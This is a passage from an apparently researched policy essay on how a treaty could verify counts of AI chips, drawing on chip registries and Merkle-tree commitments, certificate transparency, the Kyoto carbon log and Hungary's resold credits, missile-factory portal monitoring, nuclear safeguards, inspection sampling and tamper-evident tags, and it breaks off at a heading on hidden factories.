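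China's regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia did not publicly prove that there was none. Nvidia's denial was plausible, since the discovery of a backdoor would have ruined its business abroad, but Chinese customers had to trust a company subject to American law. China also had a commercial motive for the accusation, because doubts about Nvidia helped Chinese chip makers. A host state could raise the same objection to avoid verification that it feared for other reasons.

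Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking, though not on remote shutdown. In December 2025, it announced software that lets data-centre customers see where their chips are, again with no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). On 30 November 2026, it made this software, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software lets Nvidia verify the chips' identities and locations during inspections by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites.

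According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers that collects basic information about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It is not a built-in GPS receiver or a remote off switch. Customers use the service to prove compliance. For these customers, though, it is no longer the kind of optional feature that Reber had contrasted with a backdoor.

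Congress is also close to requiring tracking by law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has done so every year for half a century. Chipmakers would have to verify where exported chips are and tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Neither report mentions a duty to build in remote shutdown, but a foreign buyer might wonder whether a later law would add one.

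FlexHEG's designers have tried to anticipate such fears. Their design would be open source, and the circuit that destroys the keys after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The designers also discuss workloads that no later rule could forbid. A published design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, even though experts around the world could read them.

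A treaty could limit the danger further by setting different quorums for different powers. Issuing new identities might need four of five key holders, which would make it hard for the host state to forge them. Renewing permissions for chips already in service might need only two of five, so a data centre's chips would stop working only if at least four holders refused. The host state could then renew its permissions with the help of two allies, and the verifier would lose most of its ability to switch off chips as a punishment. Many states would probably sign only on such terms.

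A state that can do without foreign chips has the simpler option of using domestic ones. In August 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, particularly for government work. A company that buys a Huawei chip instead gives up Nvidia's software and some memory bandwidth, but no foreign party holds a key to the chip.

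## Do several registries catch a false record?

A state that refuses foreign keys in its chips might still let foreigners keep copies of its registry, because a copy gives nobody the power to switch a chip off. Suppose the host state sends its list of 100,000 chips to offices in five countries every night. An inspector who compares the five copies will find that they match even if the state left 10,000 chips off the list, because every copy came from the state.

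Copies protect a record only against later changes, which is why the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow laboratory's database was useful. To catch an entry that was false from the start, a verifier needs independent records, written by different people from what they each saw. One way to tell copies from independent records is to count the parties that would have to lie. One party's lie is enough to put a false entry in five copies, but three parties would have to lie if the entry also had to match a memory maker's invoices and a foreign packager's delivery notes.

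Thousands of computers may store an entry on a blockchain, such as the one in *ICtoken*, but their copies are not independent records because one party wrote the entry.

### How a Merkle tree fixes a list

The host state may not want to hand over its whole list, which would show a rival where every chip is. It could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a fingerprint of the list computed with a hash function. The fingerprint has a fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If the state publishes the fingerprint today and shows the list next year, anybody can recompute the fingerprint and see whether the list has changed.

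If the whole list has a single fingerprint, however, an inspector would need all the records to check one chip. The American computer scientist Ralph Merkle solved this problem in the late 1970s with what is now called a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

The table shows a tree for eight chip records, with a toy rule in place of a real hash function. The rule combines two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by three, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

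| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Chip records 1 to 8 | 14, 52, 37, 81, 43, 09, 25, 72 |
| Pairs | 94, 92, 38, 47 |
| Groups of four | 74, 61 |
| Root | 83 |

The first pair, for example, is 3 × 14 + 52 = 94. The state publishes only the root, 83.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the record of chip 3 was on the list. The inspector computes the record's fingerprint, 37, and the state supplies three others: 81, 94 and 61. The inspector then works up the tree:

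3 × 37 + 81 = 192, which gives 92

3 × 94 + 92 = 374, which gives 74

3 × 74 + 61 = 283, which gives 83

The result matches the published root, so the record was on the list. Even for a list of 100,000 chips, the proof takes only 17 fingerprints, or about half a kilobyte.

If the state had changed the record of chip 3, its fingerprint might be 64 instead of 37. The same steps would then give 73, 55 and a root of 26. The toy rule has only 100 possible roots, so a cheat could quickly find a false record that gives 83. A 256-bit hash function, by contrast, has about 10⁷⁷ possible roots.

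The proof also reveals the fingerprint of the neighbouring record, chip 4. Because ECIDs follow a pattern of lot, wafer and position, an inspector could guess that record, hash the guess and check the result against the fingerprint. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

A list can also grow without losing its history. If the state adds eight more records with a combined fingerprint of 20, the new root is computed as 3 × 83 + 20 = 269, which gives 69. Anybody who wrote down the old root needs only the 20 to check that the first eight records are still there and unchanged. With a real hash function, a state that had deleted one of them could not find a number that passed this check. This is useful only if the registry never edits a row and records each move or sale as a new one.

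Daily roots would therefore expose deletions and limit back-dating to about a day. If staff wrote an entry on 9 May and dated it 2 May, it would be missing from the lists behind the roots for 2 to 8 May. But an owner who publishes only roots could enter two rows for the same chip and later show whichever one suited it. Sorting the list by identifier would put the two rows side by side, although somebody the verifier trusts would have to check the order of the whole list. None of this would reveal a chip left off the list, because an incomplete list also has a valid root.

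### Public logs of website certificates

The largest working system of this kind protects websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and nearly all of these authorities can vouch for any site. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

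The attack came to light when an Iranian user saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys for Google's own sites. DigiNotar's signature on the certificate was valid, so showing that the certificate was false required a record that DigiNotar had not written.

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, which are growing Merkle trees that anyone can download. Chrome rejects a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. The logs accept certificates without any check that they are legitimate, so it is up to website owners to search for ones they never requested. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of the American security company Symantec had issued without permission. Symantec said it had been an internal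 test.

A log of chips would lack both of these protections. Website owners look for false certificates in their own names, but no owner will complain about a chip that the host state left out of the log. Browsers also reject unlogged certificates, while a chip in a secret data centre works whether or not it is logged.

A dishonest log could also show different versions to different readers. For instance, it could sign one root for the public and another, which covers a false certificate, for the victim. Each version is a complete tree, so every proof from it is valid. The victim can detect this only by comparing roots with somebody else. If the two roots cover the same number of entries but differ, the log's signatures on them prove that it cheated. Chrome reduces the risk by requiring promises from at least two logs with different operators, but browsers have been slow to build in routine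 comparison of roots.

Comparison would be easier under a treaty because there would be far fewer readers. A 256-bit root is 64 characters long, so two embassies could check it by telephone. The treaty could also require the host state to print the root where every reader sees the same text. Surety, an American company that certifies the dates of documents, began printing its fingerprints in the *New York Times* in 1995. Inspectors at Site A and Site B could compare one line of text to find out whether the host state had shown them different registries.

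### A commitment to TSMC's records

In a blog post about TSMC's records, nacicankaya proposes that the company start publishing such a root now. Each time TSMC added a batch of identifiers to its archive, it would publish a new root without saying how large the batch was. The identifiers would stay secret, though TSMC could show them to cleared inspectors later. The scheme would cost almost nothing.

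The first of the proposal's two purposes is to protect evidence from smugglers. In December 2025, American authorities broke up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. An insider helping such a network might alter TSMC's records to hide which chips had gone missing. nacicankaya points out that Taiwan detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, after investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of confidential screens. This is weak evidence that an insider could alter records, because photographing a screen requires much less access than changing a production database.

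The second purpose is to give a future treaty a starting list that neither the United States nor China controls. The argument for publishing soon is that a root published today predates any dispute. If TSMC waited until a treaty was under negotiation, each side could suspect that the other had already pressured the company.

A commitment would lock in a false first list as firmly as a true one. In reply, nacicankaya argues that a cheat would have had to start implausibly early. This is persuasive for most of TSMC's output, but it weakens with each year of delay, because since 2022 export controls have given some buyers a reason to want unrecorded chips.

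A truthful archive can also mislead about who received the chips. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, apparently for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's archive would presumably list such dies correctly, but under the wrong customer. nacicankaya accepts that a commitment establishes only what was made and that finding out where it went is harder. As a solution, Zhang and Guin proposed in 2019 that each company sign the ECID when it hands the chip on.

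The root would also be useless without the archived records. A government that gained control of TSMC could not alter the old records unnoticed, but it could destroy or withhold them. TSMC could guard against this by keeping encrypted copies in several countries. Copies help here because the danger is losing access to the records rather than having a false entry in them.

### Comparing suppliers' records

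Independent records of AI chips already exist, because several companies contribute to each chip and keep their own accounts. The companion website to If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, includes a draft treaty with notes. According to the notes, chip production would be fairly easy to monitor because so few companies are involved. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. The notes suggest monitoring memory production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with inputs such as lithography machines.

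Some records would be more useful than others against the host state. The table assumes that the state controls its own designer and fab but depends on foreign companies for memory and packaging.

| Record keeper | What it counts | Effect of 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (host state) | Chips ordered | None, because the designer is in on the plan |
| Fab (host state) | Wafers used and working dies | None, if the fab reports good dies as scrap |
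| Memory maker (abroad) | Memory stacks sold | 80,000 more stacks |
| Packager (abroad) | Chips finished and shipped | 10,000 more chips |
| Declared buyers | Chips received | None, because the secret project is not among them |

The memory maker's figure assumes eight stacks per chip, as in some leading AI chips. A verifier could check the figure with a balance like those used to account for nuclear material. The verifier would add the year's opening stock of memory stacks to the stacks the state bought, then subtract those in declared chips, scrap and closing stock, which should leave zero.

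In practice, some memory stacks will be unaccounted for even if the state hides no chips, because stacks break during packaging and companies make mistakes. Suppose the verifier can account for the 800,000 stacks in the host state's 100,000 declared chips to within 3%, or 24,000 stacks. At eight stacks per chip, 10,000 hidden chips would need 80,000 stacks, more than three times the uncertainty, and would stand out. Hiding only 2,000 chips would take 16,000 stacks, which could pass as ordinary error. The most the state could hide this way in one year is about 3,000 chips. These numbers are illustrative, and a real verifier would have to measure the uncertainty before relying on it.

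A state could hide 2,000 chips every year. Whether the verifier would notice depends on the kind of error in its estimates. Random errors partly cancel out over time, so the uncertainty in the total grows only with the square root of the number of years. An error in the same direction every year adds up as fast as the hidden chips do.

| Years | Stacks in hidden chips | Uncertainty if errors are random | Uncertainty if the error repeats |
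|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 48,000 | 42,000 | 72,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 54,000 | 120,000 |

If errors were random, the hidden chips would stand out from the third year. The host state would therefore want an error that repeats every year, and the obvious one is to exaggerate how many stacks break during packaging. Claiming to scrap an extra 2% each year would cover all 16,000 stacks. A foreign packager's records would contradict the claim, but if the state did its own packaging, the verifier would have to ask for the broken stacks.

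Serial numbers could make the balance much tighter. The industry standard for high-bandwidth memory provides for a unique number in each stack, which test equipment can read. If the memory maker reported the number of each stack it sold and the registry listed the numbers of the eight stacks in each chip, the verifier would know which stacks were missing as well as how many. An inspector who found an undeclared chip could also trace its memory to a particular sale.

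The state could also fit its declared chips with seven memory stacks instead of eight, which would free up 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 hidden chips. An inspector could catch this by X-raying a few packages and counting the stacks. The state could give the hidden chips fewer stacks, but with only two each they would have a quarter of the memory and bandwidth, which would make them much less useful for training large models.

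Stocks from before the treaty are a more serious problem. If the state had secretly stored 400,000 memory stacks, it could build 50,000 chips without buying any more, and the annual balance would never show those chips. The memory makers' old sales records could reveal such a stock if the makers had sold directly to the host state rather than through intermediaries.

The suppliers are also not fully independent, because a memory maker earns money from every stack it sells and its government may be friendly to the host state. Foreign suppliers are most useful if they are in several countries and face penalties for false reports.

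### What the carbon log checks

States have already built a network of national registries with a shared log to trade rights to emit greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits for industralised states for 2008 to 2012. It divided these limits into numbered units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. According to *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*, by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), 38 parties set up national registries to hold their units. A separate registry issued credits for projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

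The secretariat also ran the International Transaction Log, which held no units of its own. Before a registry moved a unit abroad, it sent the log a proposal with the unit's serial number. According to the UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log*, the log either cleared the proposal or returned an error code, and an error code required the registry to stop the transaction. The UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) describes the log's design, which has close parallels with a chip registry.

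| Question | Did the log check it? | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does the registry hold this unit? | Yes | Does the seller's registry list this chip? |
| Has anyone already cancelled or retired it? | Yes | Has anyone reported the chip destroyed? |
| Is a new unit's serial number unused? | Yes | Is the identifier unique? |
| Has the state issued more units than its limit allows? | Yes | Has it registered more chips than its quota allows? |
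| Has the unit moved between ordinary accounts in one registry? | No | Has the chip moved between data centres in the host state? |
| Are the state's emission figures true? | No | Did the fab make more chips than it declared? |

The log would therefore catch a double registration, even if the two entries were in different countries. It also compared its records with each registry's, starting with total holdings. If those differed, it compared serial numbers and then the history of each transaction. The design called for regular comparisons of serial numbers even when the totals matched, because errors can cancel out. A chip registry would need the same rule. If the host state deleted 10,000 real chips from its registry and added 10,000 imaginary ones, the total would not change.

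### Hungary's resold credits

In March 2010, the Hungarian government announced that it had sold 1.74 million project credits that companies had already used. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, a company had to surrender a permit to its government for each tonne it emitted, and could surrender some project credits instead. This surrender counted only under the European system. Under the Kyoto rules, the credits remained valid until the government retired them by counting them towards its own national limit.

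Hungary had not retired the credits. Its accounts for the end of 2009, published by the UNFCCC, appear to show 2.9 million project credits in holding accounts and none retired. According to Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010), Hungary instead retired some of its own surplus units and resold the credits, which fetched slightly more and came with fewer restrictions on how it could spend the revenue. The network says this was not illegal in itself but calls it laundering. Hungary's environment ministry reportedly said it had cancelled its own units, not retired them. The UNFCCC accounts for the end of 2010 fit the network's version better, since they appear to list 49.6 million state units as retired and none as cancelled.

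The international log had no grounds to reject the credits, because Hungary's registry held them, their serial numbers were genuine, and nobody had cancelled or retired them. One unit would still count for each tonne under the Kyoto limits. The EU had a second log for its stricter rules, but it did not check whether a credit had already been surrendered until a company tried to surrender it. A company could therefore unknowingly buy a used credit and find out later that it was worthless in Europe.

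Hungary said its contract barred the buyer from using the credits in the European system, but they ended up there after several resales. Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, says the first buyer was a Hungarian company. Climate Action Network names a Hong Kong firm, which may have been a later buyer. When traders learned in mid-March that used credits were on sale at BlueNext, an exchange in Paris, some sellers offered credits for as little as €1.50, against an average of about €12 the year before. Sartor concludes that the affair was not technically fraud, but that someone in the chain had acted dishonestly.

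Nine states besides Hungary had left used credits in accounts from which they could, in theory, have resold them. A chip registry could leave a similar gap if its parties defined a status differently. For example, a national registry might mark a chip as "withdrawn" when a data centre replaces it, while the international log recognises only "destroyed". The state could then send the withdrawn chip anywhere within its borders without making a false entry.

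A routine review a few months later did not examine the resale, because it covered 2009. In *Standard Independent Assessment Report*, Nagata (2010), an official at Japan's economy ministry, found that Hungary's report of its rejected transactions matched the international log. This was a useful check on Hungary's reporting, but both records came from proposals that Hungary's own registry had sent. Nagata learned more by comparing documents with different origins. Hungary's website listed no domestic emission-cutting projects, although its accounts showed that it had issued credits for some.

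The EU closed the gap with *Commission Regulation (EU) No 920/2010* (2010), which bars anyone from surrendering a used credit again or moving it back to a trading account. Under the same regulation, a national administrator who wants to reverse a mistaken surrender must propose the reversal within 30 working days, and a central administrator must approve it. A similar time limit in a chip treaty would stop a state from claiming years later that its original inventory was too low, as Guinea did with its timber.

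In January 2011, hackers broke into EU registry accounts in five countries and stole what officials believed were several million permits. According to Sartor, only half of the 27 member states had by then adopted the minimum security standards the EU had approved the previous April. The thieves used the owners' accounts, and the permits were genuine, so checks on serial numbers would not have stopped the transfers. In theory, anyone could have traced the stolen permits by their numbers, but the Commission said it had no mandate to publish a list of them.

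The EU planned to replace its 30 national registries with a single one from 2012. That removes the weakest registries, but also a second record that could contradict the first. A central registry would be a good way to enforce common rules under a chip treaty, provided suppliers kept their own records outside it.

Unlike a chip, a Kyoto unit exists only as a registry entry, so nobody can use an unlisted one. The closest equivalent to an undeclared chip is a tonne of gas that a state leaves out of its emission figures. The log could not detect such omissions because states compiled the figures themselves. Foreign experts reviewed the figures, and a committee could adjust them, but the experts worked mainly from what each state had submitted.

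Scientists have detected unreported gas production under another treaty by measuring the air. The Montreal Protocol required states to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010, and they reported that they had. In 2018, researchers showed that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The producers may have been hiding their output from the Chinese government as well as from other states. The official reports agreed with one another throughout, and scientists found the discrepancy using monitoring stations that did not rely on those reports. Chips give off nothing that a distant station could recognise, so a verifier who wants a similar measurement has to count them as they leave the factory.

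## Can chips be counted without trusting the manufacturer?

Arms-control inspectors have counted weapons on a rival's territory since the 1980s, even though the inspected state built the missiles, kept the list of them and owned the factory. They learned a good deal by standing at factory gates, reading numbers off the missiles and collecting dust that the host had not cleaned up.

### Thirteen years at two factory gates

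The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of these, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans in particular insisted on portal monitoring, the permanent foreign inspection of everything that leaves a factory's gates. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

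Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of an official American history, describes a team that patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked every road vehicle and railcar that left. The inspectors worked in pairs around the clock, and Soviet escorts attended every measurement. Each month's report had two originals, one for each government, so neither could change the record unnoticed.

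Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the gates at Magna each week. The United States had to declare any outgoing vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres wide. Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Measurements from outside could not rule out an SS-20 leaving Votkinsk in a canister that supposedly held an SS-25. The treaty therefore allowed the Americans to install CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside a closed railcar. When it was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its data storage, operating procedures and safety. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Americans watched it while the two governments argued. Eight days later, the Soviets moved it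 out without an X-ray and sent two more after it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the inspectors got one canister opened and that the American secretary of state protested. By the end of the month, the two sides had agreed on new procedures and the machine was in use.

The INF inspections at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. No public record shows a banned missile leaving either plant. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles that also let them read the identifiers on new mobile missiles. A chip treaty could likewise station inspectors at the factory to read each chip's ECID as it leaves.

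Chips would be harder to monitor than INF missiles. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single SS-20 at the factory gate would have proved a violation. If the host state is allowed to make 100,000 chips, an inspector who sees one leave can't tell whether it is within the limit. The draft treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest that the parties could ban all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that fabs made none, though the world would lose the benefit of new chips for harmless uses.

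The violation that helped end the INF Treaty involved a different missile, the 9M729, a banned cruise missile that Russia developed after the monitoring had stopped. American officials accused Russia of testing it and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Baker calculates that the accusation came about five years after development began. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so he thinks the United States found out before Russia had gained a substantial advantage. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

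### Missile numbers under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side's long-range missiles and bombers. It dropped permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and relied more on identifiers. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspected side put a permanent identifier on each missile and bomber "using its own technology" and gave the other side a list. Inspectors could read the identifier only from a spot their escort chose.

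Under New START, Russia numbered its own missiles, much as a host state might write the ECIDs in a chip registry, so in principle it could have put one number on two missiles. Two other features of the treaty made that risky. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile. Each side also had satellites that could see missile silos, submarine bases and airfields, so it could estimate the size of the other's force without the identifiers, which helped it tell one missile from another. Satellites cannot count chips inside a building, so a chip verifier needs another source for the total.

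Inspectors made more than 300 visits under New START before the United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia barred inspectors from returning in August 2022, citing difficulties with access to American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In February 2023, it suspended the treaty itself and stopped sending notifications. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that without the notifications it had lost one of its main ways of learning which weapons Russia had eliminated or converted, and that it could not certify Russia's compliance.

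New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A chip treaty would also lose most of its inspection evidence if the host state stopped cooperating. The verifier would keep the numbers its staff had already read and the photographs they had taken, so it matters that inspectors send these home regularly.

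### What dust revealed in North Korea

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and had the samples analysed abroad.

A laboratory can estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel by measuring the americium in a sample. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so any in the sample has built up since then. The table shows roughly what a laboratory in 1992 would expect to find.

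| Year of separation | Americium-241 atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 5 |
| 1990 | 10 |
| 1989 | 16 |

If North Korea's declaration had been true, all the samples should have pointed to separation in 1990, but they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had prepared its declaration and its buildings for the inspectors, but it could not change the rate of radioactive decay, which was used to date the samples.

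The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outside estimates of the hidden plutonium ranged from very little to enough for one or two bombs.

A chip contains no record of how many others the factory made, and dust from a declared fab would only confirm that it makes chips, which is already known. The closest thing to a physical record of production is the fab's scrap. If a manufacturer diverted 10,000 dies and reported them as scrap, the scrap would be 10,000 dies short.

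### Baker's design for a chip factory

Baker's 2023 report describes how to adapt nuclear verification methods to chips. He offers the design to show that reliable accounting is possible, and states that it is not a policy proposal. It covers three ways of making chips in secret: declared machines producing more than the state reports, undeclared machines running inside a declared fab, and an entirely undeclared fab.

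To detect under-reporting, Baker suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on what the fab buys, and portal monitoring. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines by comparing the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and by watching for machine parts coming in through the gate. He would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites the state has not declared, to find undeclared fabs. To prevent false reports of destroyed chips, he suggests making the state store old chips for a set period before destroying them, so that they would be too outdated to be worth hiding.

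| Method | What the verifier counts | How the host state might hide 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Portal monitoring | Wafers and dies that leave the fab | Carry out bare dies in small parcels |
| Instruments on machines | Wafers processed | Report working dies as scrap |
| Procurement checks | Blank wafers, chemicals and machines bought | Use old stock or domestic suppliers |
| Random inspection | Chips at declared data centres | Keep the chips somewhere else |

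Portal monitoring is much harder for chips than for missiles. A large AI die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 10,000 bare dies weigh about 15 kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors could not find them by size alone and would have to search every parcel, bin and employee, in a fab that may employ thousands of people. Finished servers are far easier to spot, because 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers that each weigh more than 100 kilograms. But once the dies have left the fab, the state can assemble the servers in any warehouse.

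Instruments on the machines would have to be precise. At 60 dies per wafer and a 60% yield, 10,000 extra chips need about 280 extra wafers. A fab that handles 20,000 wafers a month, most of them for other products, would process that many in about ten hours. The extra wafers would also be only about 0.1% of the blank wafers the fab bought that year, too few to stand out in procurement checks. Records of memory sales, which a verifier can compare with declared chips, are much more sensitive. An instrument could be more sensitive if it counted only the wafers that pass under the masks for AI chips, but the verifier would then need to know that the state had no second set of masks.

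These methods probably work best in combination, so that the verifier does not have to trust the yield the fab reports. Suppose an instrument counts 2,800 wafers of AI chips, which carry 168,000 dies. Inspectors follow the wafers to the packaging plant, where the fab may package 100,000 dies. The inspectors then watch machinery crush the other 68,000.

A good die that the fab reports as scrap is now crushed with the rest. If the state removed 10,000 dies before the crushing, it would need extra wafers to make up the missing scrap, and the instrument would count those wafers. The state would have to deceive both the instrument and the people watching the scrap. Engineers do need to study some failed dies, but they could do so in a room with its own monitored exit.

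Baker counts at least five layers of defence against chips reaching secret locations, including tips from insiders. He tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, because similar methods have worked well in the past. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but few attempts to cheat them are known, and a successful one might have gone undetected. The layers are also not fully independent. Cameras, instruments and gate inspectors all operate on the host state's territory, so a government that expels the inspectors removes several layers at once.

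### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Baker's sampling formula follows from the odds that every check misses. If M of the world's N chips violate the treaty, n random checks all miss with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of detection, that has to fall to 10%:

n = log(0.1) / log(1 − M/N)

If 100,000 of the 2.5 billion chips in his extreme case were in violation (M/N = 0.00004), inspectors would need to sample about 58,000 chips (n). If only 10,000 were, they would need to sample about 580,000. If a violation could do harm within three months, inspectors would have to repeat the sampling four times a year, quadrupling the annual total in both cases.

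Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its annual inventories, assuming that inspectors visit 80% of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each. The agency also checks about 25,000 seals. Even the higher figure for chips is only three or four times the IAEA's current workload. The task would grow if the world made more chips, but Baker argues that production could grow greatly only if the world economy grew too, so the burden relative to the economy would rise by a factor of eight at most.

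Baker also estimates the loss from these interruptions. Inspectors looking for 10,000 violating chips examine about 0.023% of all chips, whatever the total. If each examination stops 100 chips for a day, the loss is 0.006% of a year's computing. Even under his very cautious assumption that AI chips make up the entire world economy, the loss is only about three times what he calculates for nuclear inspections. The estimate leaves out the fabs, where he assumes inspectors can verify output without stopping production. If they cannot, he says, the losses could be much higher.

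The formula fails for undeclared chips at secret sites, because the population that the inspector samples contains none of them. M is then zero, so the formula divides by log(1), which is zero. No number of checks in that population would find the chips.

Inspectors are more likely to find duplicate identifiers with one large sample than with several small ones whose readings are never compared. Suppose the host state has made 10,000 pairs of chips with matching identifiers and keeps all of them at declared sites. If an inspector reads a random 1% of the chips at those sites, the chance that both chips of a particular pair are in the sample is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 10,000 pairs, the inspector finds one on average and has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Doubling the sample to 2% quadruples the average to four pairs and raises the chance of finding at least one to 98%.

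The table shows what happens if the state moves one chip of each pair, the twin, to a hidden site.

| Twins still at declared sites | 1% sample: pairs found on average | Chance of at least one | 2% sample: pairs found on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 4 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 2 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

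Reading every chip at every declared site would not change the last row. Sampling is a cheap and effective way to make a state keep its declared chips where it says they are, but it also gives a state that wants to cheat a strong reason to use a secret site.

### Tags that the inspectors apply

Since the host state's factory writes the ECID, a verifier could attach a tag of its own to each chip at the factory exit.

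American weapons laboratories developed a tag for a similar purpose during the Cold War. They mixed flakes of a shiny mineral into clear resin and applied a patch of it to a missile. An inspector photographed the patch with light from several directions, and each direction made different flakes glint. The flakes settled at random, so even the tag's makers could not make two alike. The missile treaties instead used numbers that the owner applied.

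The IAEA uses the same idea in its simplest seals. Before an inspector fits one of these metal caps, the agency photographs the random marks inside it. When an inspector brings the cap back, staff compare the marks with the photograph. Baker's seal count shows that an international body can check about 25,000 such objects a year.

Inspectors at the gate of the packaging plant would read each chip's ECID, apply a tag and photograph it. The verifier would then have a list that the host state did not write. Inspectors would catch a duplicate ECID when the second chip reached the gate. Any chip an inspector later found without a tag would be undeclared, even if it was in the state's registry or carried the manufacturer's signature. If a pair of inspectors needed five minutes per chip, tagging 100,000 chips a year would occupy about ten people full time.

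The tag identifies the package, not the silicon inside. The resin has to break when peeled off, so that the state can't move the tag to another chip. The patch should lie across the joint between the lid and the base, so that opening the package to replace the die tears it. Engineers would also have to test whether the resin keeps its pattern for years next to a chip that gives off 700 watts of heat.

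Chips that already exist when the treaty starts need tags too. The INF Treaty is a precedent for starting quickly. In its first eight weeks, American and Soviet inspectors made more than 150 visits to check each other's declared stocks. But chips far outnumber missiles. If the world had ten million AI chips, tagging them at the same speed would take about 1,000 people a year. Sealing whole servers of eight chips would reduce that to about 120, but inspectors would then have to break the seal whenever a technician replaced a part.

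Tags make the discovery of a secret data centre conclusive, because the state can no longer explain an untagged chip as a clerical error in its own registry, but they don't help the verifier find the data centre.

### Hidden factories

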